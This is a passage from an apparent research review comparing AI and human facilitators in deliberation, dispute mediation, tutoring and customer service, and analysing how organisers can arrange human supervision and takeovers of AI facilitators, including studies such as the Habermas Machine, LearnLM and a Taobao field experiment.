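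The automated moderator on Stanford's deliberation platform controls turns much more strictly. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that it limits each speaker to 45 seconds, nudges people who have not spoken and asks the group whether it has covered a proposal well enough to move on. Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) describes how an early version dealt with insults. When software scored a remark as toxic, the platform privately asked the other participants, on their own screens, whether it was offensive, which a human moderator could not do while the speaker was still talking. If most said yes, the platform muted the speaker for a few minutes.

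A Finnish experiment provides the best comparison of automated and human moderators. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund randomly assigned 671 people to discuss citizens' initiatives on drugs and fuel face to face with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on a platform with automated moderation. Participants in all three groups learned about the topics and became less polarised, and their opinions shifted in the same direction, to slightly different degrees. Lovio, in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, reports that participants' experience was also similar and that automated moderation cost considerably less. Lovio works for Sitra, one of the organisers, and Stanford was a partner.

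This is good evidence that an organiser can run a whole event without human moderators and get similar results. It is weaker evidence of what a moderator contributes, because everyone received the same briefing materials and could question experts, which may account for most of the learning. Groups had about ten members, so an even split would give only about 22 groups per format, too few to rule out a modest effect. The results also concern opinions and knowledge more than how people treated each other. *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, by Backström, Grönlund and colleagues, studies the same event and reports that there was no systematic evidence on whether the format affects qualities such as perspective-taking and political trust.

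A larger American project offers weaker evidence. In 2021, 962 people discussed climate policy in 104 groups on the Stanford platform. Their ratings of the platform were at least as high as those from earlier projects with human moderators. But the earlier projects involved different people and different events, and the 2021 control group did not deliberate, so we cannot tell from these ratings which kind of moderator is better.

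### Calming a dispute

Hale and Gratch had 164 online participants each play a seller in a dispute with a buyer who claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey. Both sides have posted negative reviews, and they bargain by text over a refund, the reviews and apologies. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, a human mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. The researchers had GPT-4o play every buyer to make sure there was a conflict to mediate.

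The human mediators were again online workers. They had the same written guidance as the AI and earned a bonus if the two sides reached a good deal. Human and AI mediators could see what each side cared about most. They could also speak after any message, so slow typing was less of a handicap than in a free-flowing chat.

An LLM scored the emotion in the sellers' messages on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly when a human mediator spoke, or in the unmediated disputes at the moments when the AI would have spoken. This last comparison matters because mediators tend to step in when tempers are high, and tempers often cool a little anyway.

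The emotion scores correlated moderately with human ratings of anger (0.58) but hardly at all with ratings of sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The result is therefore most believable for anger, but the difference between the conditions for anger alone narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

Calmer sellers were not clearly more likely to settle. One side walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. Because there were so few disputes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI and a human runs from 30 percentage points fewer walk-aways with the AI to 8 points more.

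The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. A typical AI message offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, whereas one human mediator told the parties only that both would "have to make some compromises". When the two sides cared about different things, the AI's disputes tended to end with more total value for both, although this result was borderline (p = 0.056). Proposing specific deals helps the parties, but it also gives the mediator more influence over the result, so a supervisor has more steering to watch for.

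### Bringing in a human when emotions rise

The dispute experiment does not support, as a general rule, the advice organisers often hear to bring in a human whenever emotions rise. If the supervisor is untrained, following this advice would replace an AI mediator that reduced negative emotion with a human who, on average, did not, when the parties were angriest.

The experiment also doesn't show that an AI should handle every heated session. The sellers were role-playing an argument about a jersey with an AI buyer. They had no history with the buyer, no reason to fear it, and no home or family at stake. They learned in a debriefing that the buyer, and in some cases the mediator, was an AI. Angry people who know from the start that their mediator is an AI might react differently.

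Reducing negative emotion may not be the right goal. Hale and Gratch cite a survey by Douglas and Coburn in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely. Anger can reveal what somebody cares about. On the library panel, a resident who shouts about Sunday closing may be about to explain that Sunday is her only day off. A skilled mediator might let her continue, and would then do a better job than the AI but score worse on a measure of negative emotion.

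Strong emotion is a good reason for a supervisor to start paying close attention, but not to take over automatically. The case for a human is much stronger if someone makes a threat, reveals abuse or asks for a person. It then holds even if the human is no better at calming people, because it rests on responsibility and on participants' claim to be heard. An untrained supervisor has no such reason to step into an ordinary shouting match about opening hours.

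A supervisor who takes over a dispute can still use the AI's help. In an earlier study by Hale, Gratch and others, human mediators achieved better outcomes when their behaviour was closer to what an LLM would have suggested. This is only a correlation, and good mediators may simply agree with good advice, but it is a reason to keep showing the supervisor the AI's suggestions.

### Drafting common ground

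The best-known comparison of humans and AI at drafting is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024), which introduced a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write their opinion in private. One LLM drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then returns the draft that would win a vote if members ranked the drafts as predicted. Members privately write critiques of that draft, and the system revises it.

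To compare the machine with humans, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and paid them a generous bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and the human ones 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

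The human mediators also had no critiques. In other groups, members preferred the machine's revised statements to its first versions about two-thirds of the time, so the humans might also have improved their statements if they had received critiques. The machine ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 model, and current LLMs write much better, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that an AI could beat briefly trained amateurs at this kind of writing.

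Critics objected more to the word "deliberation" than to the numbers. The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argued in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who write alone and exchange text only with a machine are not deliberating. In his view, people come to understand each other's values through disagreement and friction, and the experiment did not measure whether participants gained trust, respect or empathy. He also worried that people who think an AI is neutral will examine its statements less critically. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related objection from Volpe, that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with free discussion. According to Volpe, Habermas himself did not argue that deliberation should aim at consensus.

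The machine's developers replied in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They accept that private written exchanges may do little to build trust and empathy, but suggest that people may be more honest when the rest of the group cannot see who wrote what. They say it is an open empirical question whether a good proposal requires personal bonds. They also argue that a system able to include thousands of people helps those who would otherwise be left out. The machine has no role in live discussion, and a human facilitator could edit its drafts before the group sees them.

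The reply is convincing where the group mainly needs an agreed text, such as a recommendation to a council. It is much less convincing where participants must keep living or working together, because a statement they all endorse may not improve their relationship. In either case, a supervisor gains little by rewriting an AI's draft to read better and should instead check whether it represents everyone. The outside judges found no advantage for the AI on that point, and after the critique round it tended to give minority views more than their share of weight.

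### What trained facilitators might add

Professional facilitators are expensive, which helps explain why so few experiments include them. Alsobay and colleagues looked up 316 American facilitators in an online directory and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. Parisi and colleagues left human facilitators out of their study partly because of cost and partly because individual facilitators differ so much. That variation matters to an organiser because the supervisor who takes over may be far better or worse than the average facilitator in any trial.

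Short text chats also suit an AI unusually well. It can read every message at once and write a long summary in seconds, while a human facilitator cannot use tone of voice, see faces or suggest a coffee break. Ashish Goel, one of the Stanford platform's designers, told Stanford HAI that a human moderator can read body language, knows which topics will be sensitive and can sense undercurrents in the room. Newer AI systems may have narrowed that gap since 2020, but none of the experiments here tested whether they have.

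Yen-Ting Hsu, a Taiwanese practitioner, pointed out in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Better than Human?* (2025) that equal speaking time does not give people equal influence, because those with more education and confidence can make a persuasive case faster. In 45 seconds, a lawyer on the library panel may win over the group while a shy teenager is still getting started. A good facilitator might notice this and encourage the teenager, or ask everyone to write ideas on sticky notes instead. None of these experiments measured this kind of professional judgement.

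Training does not guarantee good facilitation either. Alice Siu, who leads work on the Stanford platform, said at the same event that some human moderators kept adding their own views even after repeated training, and that this discouraged participants from speaking openly. Siu has an interest in the automated alternative, but an organiser should still take the warning seriously, because a supervisor who takes over from the AI could steer the discussion in the same way.

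Organisers can test their own supervisors without spending much time or money. They can pause recordings of difficult practice sessions where things went wrong and ask the supervisor and the AI what each would say next. People who do not know which reply came from the AI can then judge both. This tests only their wording and does not show how a live group would respond, but it uses the actual supervisor and AI, and the moments when a takeover is most likely.

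| Task | What the evidence favours | Main comparison | Humans tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out information | AI | 2.5 more facts than with a human (Alsobay and colleagues) | Online workers |
| Getting every member to contribute | AI, weakly | 61% of groups against 47% (Alsobay and colleagues) | Online workers |
| Not distracting the group | Human | AI 0.38 points more distracting out of 5 (Alsobay and colleagues) | Online workers |
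| Helping the group choose correctly | Neither | 23% with AI, 30% with a human, not significant (Alsobay and colleagues) | Online workers |
| Reducing negative emotion in a dispute | AI, weakly | Significant fall with AI only (Hale and Gratch) | Online workers |
| Getting a dispute settled | Neither | 47% walked away with AI, 58% with a human, not significant (Hale and Gratch) | Online workers |
| Drafting a statement members endorse | AI | Preferred 56% to 44% (Tessler and colleagues) | Group members with brief training |
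| Representing the minority in a statement | Neither | No difference according to outside judges (Tessler and colleagues) | Group members with brief training |
| Moderating a whole deliberative event | Neither | Similar learning and opinion change (Herne and Grönlund) | Human moderators |
| Reading the room, handling threats, repairing relationships | No evidence | None | None |
| Taking over from an AI in difficulty | No evidence | None | None |

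## Choosing who can interrupt the AI, and how

An AI facilitator often does routine work at least as well as an untrained person, so organisers do not need to put a human in charge of every session. They still have to decide who can interrupt the AI, and how much of that person's attention to pay for. The five main arrangements range from a human who leads the session with AI help to participants who manage alone and call a human if they need one. No experiment has compared all five, and the evidence comes from separate studies of focus groups, tutoring, student meetings and robots, so much of it applies to live facilitation only by analogy.

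### A human host with AI help backstage

In the most cautious arrangement, a human facilitator runs the session and the AI advises them privately. It might suggest a follow-up question, list topics the group has not reached or draft a recap. Participants hear only from the facilitator, who can ignore any suggestion.

*Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (Wang and Dow, 2026) distinguishes three roles for AI. A tool makes suggestions on the moderator's own screen, a co-host posts its own messages while a human keeps control of the floor, and a host sets the agenda and the pace. The playbook draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Wang and Dow expect the AI's mistakes to matter more as its authority grows. A moderator can skip a bad question from a tool, but a group may treat a co-host's summary as official, and a host can lead the whole session in the wrong direction. People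 can also ignore text in a side panel more easily than a voice, so an organiser can make an AI less forceful by switching it from speech to text.

A backstage AI can still steer the discussion. Wang and Dow warn that a list of uncovered topics may push the moderator to cut off a promising exchange, and that suggested questions draw attention to some themes and away from others. This influence is hard to trace afterwards because the transcript contains only what the human said. Organisers should therefore save the AI's suggestions too, and check how often the moderator followed them.

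Practising facilitators seem to like this kind of help. *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025) reports interviews with 22 facilitators on six continents for Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google. Most would rather use AI to do new things than to automate their existing work, although many made an exception for sorting very large numbers of written contributions. They wanted a live display of themes, questions and disagreements, but warned that showing it to participants could bias their reactions or reinforce tensions. They also thought participants should be able to endorse or challenge the AI's summaries.

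The facilitators added that saving time is not always a benefit, since people often accept an agreement partly because they worked hard to reach it. The facilitators have a professional interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, especially for groups in a long conflict.

The main drawback is the cost of a skilled person for every group. That may be worth paying for a mediation between former partners or a meeting that includes someone who has made threats, but it is hard to justify for a weekly team meeting.

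### A human who approves each message

An organiser can give the AI more of the work by having it draft messages and a human approve each one. Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023) built *LLMediator*, an early system of this kind for online disputes. When the mediator presses a button, GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023) reads the last ten messages and drafts a reply. The mediator can then send the draft, edit it or give GPT-4 further instructions.

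One of their examples shows the kind of mistake approval can catch. A buyer and a seller were arguing about a camera that had broken in the post, and the mediator told GPT-4 to ask about its model, value and condition. GPT-4 drafted those questions, but put a sentence before them telling the seller that the packing was partly to blame, despite instructions not to take sides. A mediator can delete that sentence in seconds, but would find it much harder to regain the seller's confidence after sending it.

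Westermann and colleagues also describe how approval can fail. A draft may fix the mediator's mind on one approach when another would have worked better. Busy mediators may also rely on the drafts to learn what the parties said, and will then miss any draft that misstates it. The system's main intended benefit is that checking a draft should be faster than writing one, but Westermann and colleagues acknowledged that this needed testing.

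A school trial later partly tested this. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics platform, studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When pupils in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly assigned them to chat with either a human tutor or an AI called LearnLM. A human tutor had to approve every message from LearnLM. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, both chatted with pupils themselves and reviewed LearnLM's messages.

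The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. In another 2%, they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. They later reviewed the drafts they had changed and found no harmful content and only five factual errors. This review would have missed any errors in the drafts they had approved unchanged.

Most of the changes had nothing to do with accuracy. The tutor adjusted the pace in 44.3% of them, or about one draft in nine overall, often because LearnLM asked a pupil to explain an answer further when the pupil had had enough. Another 19.5% of the changes were to tone or personality. An AI facilitator that asks a tired group for more reasons makes the same kind of mistake, and a supervisor who checks only for false statements would approve the message.

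Pupils with the supervised AI learned at least as well as those with a human tutor. They solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7%, although the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. No pupil used LearnLM without a supervisor, so the trial does not show how much the supervisors' review helped. A high approval rate may mean that the drafts were good or that supervisors approved almost everything without much thought.

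After the trial, the researchers ran a small role-play to see how many chats a tutor could handle. Tutors averaged 2.3 chats at once when writing everything themselves and 3.5 when approving LearnLM's drafts. But each supervised chat took longer, 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so the estimated number of chats per hour rose by only 16%, from 35 to 41. Having tutors approve drafts saves some labour, but far less than letting the AI send its own messages.

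Unlike a pupil, a live group will usually keep talking while someone reads the AI's draft, so requiring human approval works better for joint statements, private settlement proposals and official summaries than for live remarks.

### An AI that asks before it acts

An AI can also check with participants before it intervenes, which needs no supervisor. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, tested this with a simple program that joined video meetings as a co-host and measured only how long each person spoke. The program waited at least eight minutes, and then until speaking time was very uneven or the meeting was half over. It then privately asked everyone who had spoken less than average whether they had felt able to express themselves, whether other members' behaviour had held them back, and whether they wanted to send the host anonymous feedback.

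If anyone reported a problem, the program privately sent the host a chart of speaking times and some advice. If the person blamed other members' behaviour, it also asked the most talkative member to leave more room for others.

The researchers tried this with 68 students in 12 groups, seven of which had the AI co-host. Each group ranked items for surviving at sea. All but one of the quieter participants interviewed preferred an AI that asked before intervening. They worried that it might misjudge them, but they still wanted it to ask even when the researchers told them to imagine an AI that never did. One participant who had spoken for only ten seconds in the first eight minutes said afterwards that the meeting had been going well. A supervisor who saw only the speaking times might have interrupted unnecessarily.

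Answering the questions takes effort. Of the 17 people who received them, 14 answered at least one, 11 answered both yes-or-no questions and seven answered all three. Only one wrote any feedback for the host. Organisers should therefore keep such questions short and not assume that people who don't answer have no concerns.

The interventions were much less successful than the questions. Participants' answers triggered them so rarely that the researchers triggered them by hand in two groups. One host spoke for 69% of a meeting that lasted about 13 minutes, while the median meeting lasted 28. The host later said that a quiet member would have spoken if they had anything to say. Two of the three most talkative participants interviewed never looked at the AI's messages. The third thought they were treating everyone fairly, while another person in the same meeting was frustrated that decisions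 were moving too fast.

Houtti and colleagues suggest that people feel less social pressure from an AI than from another person. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the same criticism would have worked better coming from a human. Lower pressure may help when collecting complaints, and one participant expected to answer an AI more honestly than a person. An organiser could have the AI ask participants about problems and a supervisor raise them with the host.

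Groups with the co-host rated their meetings better in some respects, such as communication problems, where their average score was 6.2 compared with 8.5 in the other groups (lower means fewer problems). But ratings were similar in groups where the AI asked questions and never intervened, so the AI's advice does not explain the difference. The researchers also treated ratings from members of the same group as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

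Asking first suits classes and workplace meetings, where the main risk is that someone feels left out. It is a poor safeguard when a participant is afraid, because they may not answer, and the host who receives the warning may be the person they fear.

### One supervisor for several sessions

A supervisor who can take over from the AI does not have to read every message, so they can watch several sessions at once and step in when one goes badly. They will probably notice a long quarrel or an AI that keeps making the same mistake, but they will miss many brief errors. In Swan's charity discussion, for instance, the AI announced the wrong figures four seconds before the end.

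Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can look after, a number they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced it in 2003. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. For facilitated sessions, the formula becomes:

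sessions = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an AI facilitator can run a residents' panel for twelve minutes before it needs three minutes of a supervisor's attention. While that panel runs alone, the supervisor can help four others, so the formula gives 12 / 3 + 1 = 5 sessions.

One supervisor can cover at most five panels, and only if the panels need help strictly in turn. Each panel needs attention for three minutes in every fifteen, or 20% of the time, so five panels would take up all of the supervisor's time. If panels need help at random, there is about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that when one panel calls, at least one of the other four already needs the supervisor. With three panels, the chance is 36% (1 − 0.8²).

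These percentages are slightly optimistic because they ignore queues. A panel that is waiting still needs help, which makes the next panel more likely to have to wait too. The last column of the table comes from a standard queueing model in which panels need help at random and each visit takes three minutes on average.

| Sessions per supervisor | Share of supervisor's time needed | Chance that another session already needs help | Average wait with a queue |
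|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 0.6 minutes |
| 3 | 60% | 36% | 1.4 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 49% | 2.4 minutes |
| 5 | 100% | 59% | 3.7 minutes |

An average wait of 3.7 minutes would use up more than a third of a ten-minute discussion. The real wait could be longer, because the calculations assume that all sessions are equally difficult and run into trouble independently, whereas panels that follow the same agenda may all reach the hardest question together. The calculations also assume that the supervisor notices and understands every problem immediately.

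Understanding a new situation can take a long time. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that the number of simulated drones one operator could be expected to handle fell by up to 67% when they included waiting times, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator dealt only with exceptions, the number fell by 36%. Supervising discussions is different from supervising drones, but if trial runs produce similar timings, a 36% reduction from five sessions to about three seems a sensible starting point.

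Organisers can also make waiting less harmful. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, points out that several alerts can arrive together even when the average workload is low, and proposes pausing only the robot that is waiting for help. A group of people is harder to pause, but an AI facilitator can suggest a short break or ask everyone to write down their views.

Sharing sessions also shortens waits. In the same queueing model, panels wait an average of 83 seconds when two supervisors cover three each, and about 37 seconds when both supervisors cover all six. However, supervisors who share panels know each one less well, and may assume that the other is already dealing with a problem.

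At the wage of $30 an hour assumed earlier, supervising three groups at once costs about 21 cents per AI message, compared with 64 cents for one group, but the supervisor will catch fewer bad messages. This arrangement suits large events with many parallel groups, like those on the Stanford platform, where software already manages speaking turns. It suits slow text disputes even better. If each dispute needs ten minutes of attention after every eight hours unsupervised, one supervisor can handle 49 disputes, according to the formula.

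### Participants who can call a human or dismiss the AI

Participants often know about problems that a supervisor cannot see. A resident will notice immediately if the AI leaves out her objection, and only she knows whether a joke about her was funny or humiliating. Organisers can give participants a button that calls a human, or let them pause or dismiss the AI themselves.

In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026) had 12 students argue about a budget in role-played teams of three, with an AI called Spritz mediating, and then asked what they would want from such a system. When Spritz detected tension, it paused the group chat, asked each member privately for their reasons and posted an anonymous summary. Students said this made disagreement less personal, but they were divided about its timing.

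Cheng and colleagues propose that an AI should offer to intervene and let the team accept, postpone or dismiss the offer. They also propose letting participants check, change or withhold their private remarks before the AI shares a version with the group. They did not test either proposal, or a button for calling a human.

Letting people check their own remarks takes little effort and could prevent serious harm, since a supervisor may not know what someone said in confidence or which details would identify them. Letting participants dismiss the AI is riskier, because three talkative residents could silence it for repeatedly inviting the fourth to speak. One student predicted that members of a deadlocked team would reject an AI's judgement by saying it did not understand the situation, and the hosts in Houtti and colleagues' study dismissed criticism just as easily. An organiser could require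 everyone's agreement to switch the AI off, but let any participant call a human privately.

*From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach called "democracy in the loop", which gives participants more control over an AI. At workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in 2024, about 70 people in all discussed how the EU should respond to AI's effects on jobs. The AI supplied information but did not facilitate. Each group had to agree on a question before a human facilitator typed it in, and then discussed the answer shown on a shared screen.

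The researchers made the process slow so that people would think about what they were asking and criticise the answers. Participants questioned what the AI had left out and which sources it had used. Those in Kraków were wary of government sources, while some in Madrid were uneasy about news media. A supervisor from elsewhere might not have anticipated either objection. This evidence comes from field notes and interviews with the facilitators, and there were no comparison groups.

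Even when participants had control, the facilitators had to explain the technology, draw out hidden assumptions and keep the discussion productive, and Ohren and colleagues concluded that human facilitation was still essential. A call button also requires someone to answer it. If participants use it often, neglect time falls and each supervisor can cover fewer sessions.

Participant control may be enough for colleagues who know each other well and use an AI to keep time. It is less reliable when one person has power over another, because the person who most needs help may be afraid to ask for it. In those sessions, a private call button is a poor replacement for a supervisor, though it is useful in addition to one.

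### Combining the arrangements

The facilitators Jigsaw interviewed said that most of their work is designing the process before anyone meets. According to Beacock and Saltz, the design should depend on whether the conversation is meant to change relationships, gather ideas or reach a decision. The same distinction also helps organisers choose the type of oversight. If the aim is to repair relationships, a skilled human host is probably worth the cost. If the aim is to gather ideas, the AI can run the discussion with light supervision, since organisers can correct most errors later. If the group must reach a decision, a human should at least approve the text before anyone votes.

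One event can combine several arrangements. Suppose a council holds nine library panels at the same time. It could hire nine human hosts, or let an AI run the panels with three supervisors shared among them. Each supervisor would watch for trouble, answer private calls from residents and approve the final summaries. But if all nine panels finished together, the supervisors would have nine summaries to check at once, possibly while residents were still calling for help. The council could avoid this by starting the panels a few minutes apart.

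## What happens when the human steps in too late or too early

A supervisor who shares nine panels with two colleagues will sometimes reach a quarrel several minutes after it started, and one who worries about being late may take over a discussion that would have recovered without help. The best evidence on late takeovers comes from online customer service, where the chats that humans took over latest went worst, although the lateness may not have been the cause. Researchers have hardly studied premature takeovers, so the evidence there comes from facilitators, mostly AI systems, that spoke at the wrong moment.

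### Late takeovers in customer service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace. The experiment ran in August 2024 and covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The AI worked for 17 days, after a two-week baseline period.

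The AI handled only standardised requests, which made up about 6% of all chats. Many were about payments. A human supervised each of these chats while personally serving other customers. Workers typically had about three chats open at once.

Supervisors could view the AI's chats on a separate screen, and two monitoring programs ran continuously. One checked the customer's wording for signs of frustration, and the other checked for requests that had moved beyond what the AI could handle. Either program could escalate a chat to the supervisor, and supervisors could also take over on their own initiative. The human then finished the chat without handing it back to the AI.

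On the standardised requests, chats in the supervised-AI group were about 15% shorter than in the other group, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a 5-point scale. Customers were not clearly more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem within a week. Because Alibaba assigned the workers at random, this is good evidence about the effects of the arrangement as a whole.

To find out when human takeovers helped, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the AI's chats by whether and how a human had stepped in. They paired each one with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish. The table gives the difference between the AI's chats and the human-only chats they were paired with.

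| How the human came in | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a technical problem | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change (+0.4 points) | No clear change (−0.01) |
| Software detected frustration | 954 | 50% longer | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor took over unprompted | 1,362 | 10% longer | −3.2 percentage points (borderline) | −0.52 |
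| No human came in | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change (−0.6 points) | −0.86 |

The durations here are percentages converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. Wang and colleagues read those estimates directly as percentages, so their figures differ (for example, 41% longer for frustrated customers and 65% shorter where no human stepped in).

Technical takeovers took longer, but customers ended up as satisfied as those who had dealt with a human throughout. In one transcript of a successful takeover, a customer had paid 653 yuan and received a refund of only 598, and the AI replied that there was no problem with the refund. The worker who took over found an unrefunded service fee and paid it back. When frustration triggered the takeover, by contrast, chats took longest, drew the lowest ratings and led to more repeat contacts.

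### Why a late takeover might fail

Wang and colleagues think timing explains much of this pattern. Technical takeovers and those that supervisors started themselves tended to come early in a chat, when customers were only mildly annoyed. Emotional escalations came later. Dividing the published averages suggests that the AI and the customer had about seven exchanges before an emotional escalation and about three before a technical one.

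On this account, delay lets frustration build until even a correct answer no longer satisfies the customer. It also leads workers who inherit an angry customer to try less hard, because they think the chat is beyond saving. Wang and colleagues compare the workers' response to learned helplessness, a psychology term for giving up after earlier efforts made no difference.

The records show somewhat less effort from workers after emotional escalations than after technical ones. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0. An LLM scored the transcripts and rated workers as taking the initiative in 44% of the emotional cases and 58% of the technical ones. It also scored their solutions lower in the emotional cases, at 1.71 out of 3 compared with 1.86. Workers showed about as much empathy in both.

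These gaps are too small to convincingly explain the loss of almost a full rating point. Another of the paper's signs of low effort is the workers' share of the exchanges, which was 43% in emotional cases and 65% in technical ones. This difference is partly arithmetical, because the longer the AI has already been talking, the smaller the worker's share will be, however hard the worker tries. Workers might also have had less to ask because the customer had already explained the problem to the AI.

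Workers may have given up more readily because of how they were paid. They earned a quality bonus on their ordinary chats, but their pay for the standardised ones depended on how many they handled. Someone who spent ten minutes winning back an angry customer earned no more than someone who ended the chat quickly. An organiser who pays supervisors by the number of sessions would create the same incentive.

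### Whether lateness was the cause

Alibaba randomised the workers but not the timing of takeovers, which depended on how each chat developed. Wang and colleagues tried to compensate by matching chats on a dozen characteristics, such as the type of problem, the worker's past performance and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was. This accounts for a customer's opening mood but not for anger that developed later. A customer who started calmly and then lost patience would be matched with one who also started calmly but probably stayed calm.

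This comparison can be misleading. Suppose one customer in ten loses patience with whoever answers and gives a rating of 2, while the other nine give a 4. A matched group of customers who all began calmly would average 3.8. If the software picks out only the impatient customers once they have become angry, that group will average 2. Its average is 1.8 points lower, even though the timing of the takeover didn't affect anyone's rating.

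The chats that no human joined are another reason to doubt that late takeovers lowered the ratings. Ratings for these chats fell by 0.86 points, almost as much as in the emotional escalations. Since these customers were no more likely to get back in touch, Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked the AI's way of communicating. That dislike could also explain much of the drop when frustration triggered a takeover. Customers with technical problems also started with the AI but gave normal ratings, so a human can apparently make up for it in some cases.

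Ratings fell by 0.52 points instead of 0.93 when supervisors started the takeover themselves, but this is weak evidence for stepping in early. Chance could explain the difference (p is about 0.11, judging by the published standard errors). Supervisors also stepped in for both technical and emotional reasons, and Alibaba's records do not separate the two. If 56% of these chats were emotional cases that did as badly as the software's emotional escalations, and the rest did as well as the technical ones, the average loss would still be 0.52 even if stepping in early had no effect on ratings.

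The rate of repeat contacts fell by 3.2 percentage points, although the same mixture of cases should have raised it by about 3.5. Supervisors may have picked the customers whose problems they knew how to fix, but the drop is still the strongest sign in the experiment that an early takeover helped.

By the time software detects anger, the session is probably already in difficulty. It is still unknown whether an earlier takeover would have prevented this.

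### What lateness can do to a group

A Taobao customer usually wants one thing, which a competent worker can often provide. People in a group may be angry with the AI, with each other or with the organiser, and replacing the AI directly addresses only their anger with the AI. Frustration with an AI facilitator could still build up much as a customer's does. A resident whose objection the AI has left out of three summaries will probably be harder to win back than one whose objection was left out once.

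Groups also differ from private chats because other people build on the mistake. Suppose the AI wrongly announces, ten minutes into the library panel, that everyone accepts Sunday closing. A supervisor who steps in a minute later only has to correct one sentence. By the twentieth minute, the residents may have agreed how to spend the savings. The supervisor then has to undo a plan that most of them like, and the resident who objected to Sunday closing appears to be spoiling it.

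An overdue intervention can also be harder to detect in a group than in a customer service chat, where frustrated customers usually complain because the chat is their only way of getting help. A group participant who feels ignored can stop talking while the others continue cheerfully, so software that looks for angry wording may miss the problem. The supervisor may discover it only when that person leaves or refuses to endorse the result.

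The finding about effort is less certain to carry over. Taobao's workers were freelancers who dealt with several customers at once and were unlikely to meet any of them again. A mediator who supervises one dispute has more reason to persist. A supervisor responsible for five panels is more like the Taobao workers, and may well give up on the angriest panel to look after the other four.

Telling people earlier that a human is available does not always help either. *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury*, from Queensland University of Technology in Australia, describes a study of when companies should tell customers this. The study used data from 145 participants, according to AdNews. Customers were more likely to become aggressive if they heard about the human only after the chatbot had failed. But for customers who felt highly involved in the interaction, hearing early was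 worse. Paula Dootson, one of the researchers, suggested that these customers may have wondered why the company had not valued them enough to provide a human from the start.

People who give up an evening to discuss their library are probably more like the highly involved customers. They might ask why a person who was available all along left them with an AI. The study tested the offer of a human rather than a takeover, so it is only weak evidence that groups could react this way.

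### What an early takeover can spoil

Stepping in too early can cut off disagreement that the group needs. Suppose two residents argue sharply about whether the library should stay open late for students or open early for pensioners, which is the question the panel has to settle. If a supervisor takes over, calms everyone down and moves to the next item, the question is left unanswered. It will probably come up again when the panel votes, with less time to discuss it.

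Silence is also easy to mistake for trouble. In *Waiting for Pepper*, Savini (2026) describes facilitating six discussions about the environment and personal freedom in which a humanoid robot, Pepper, took part as an equal member. Pepper paused for five to fifteen seconds before speaking. Savini felt a strong urge to fill these gaps, but came to believe that they gave people time to think about what they had just heard. This is one facilitator's reflection on discussions with 24 participants and no comparison group, but it describes very well the discomfort that might lead a supervisor to take over.

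An early takeover can also stop a group from resolving its own conflicts. When a resident makes a cutting remark, a neighbour may object and the speaker may apologise, all within half a minute. This shows the residents what their neighbours will and will not accept. If a supervisor steps in first, the exchange ends without an apology, and next time the residents may wait for the supervisor to deal with it.

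Experienced teachers hold back for similar reasons. In Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Knowing when to intervene in the student-centered discussion*, the lecturer Timothy Patrick McCarthy describes letting students run most of a seminar and interjecting more towards the end. Waiting is riskier for a supervisor who covers several panels, because they may not be there at the end to correct misunderstandings as a teacher would be.

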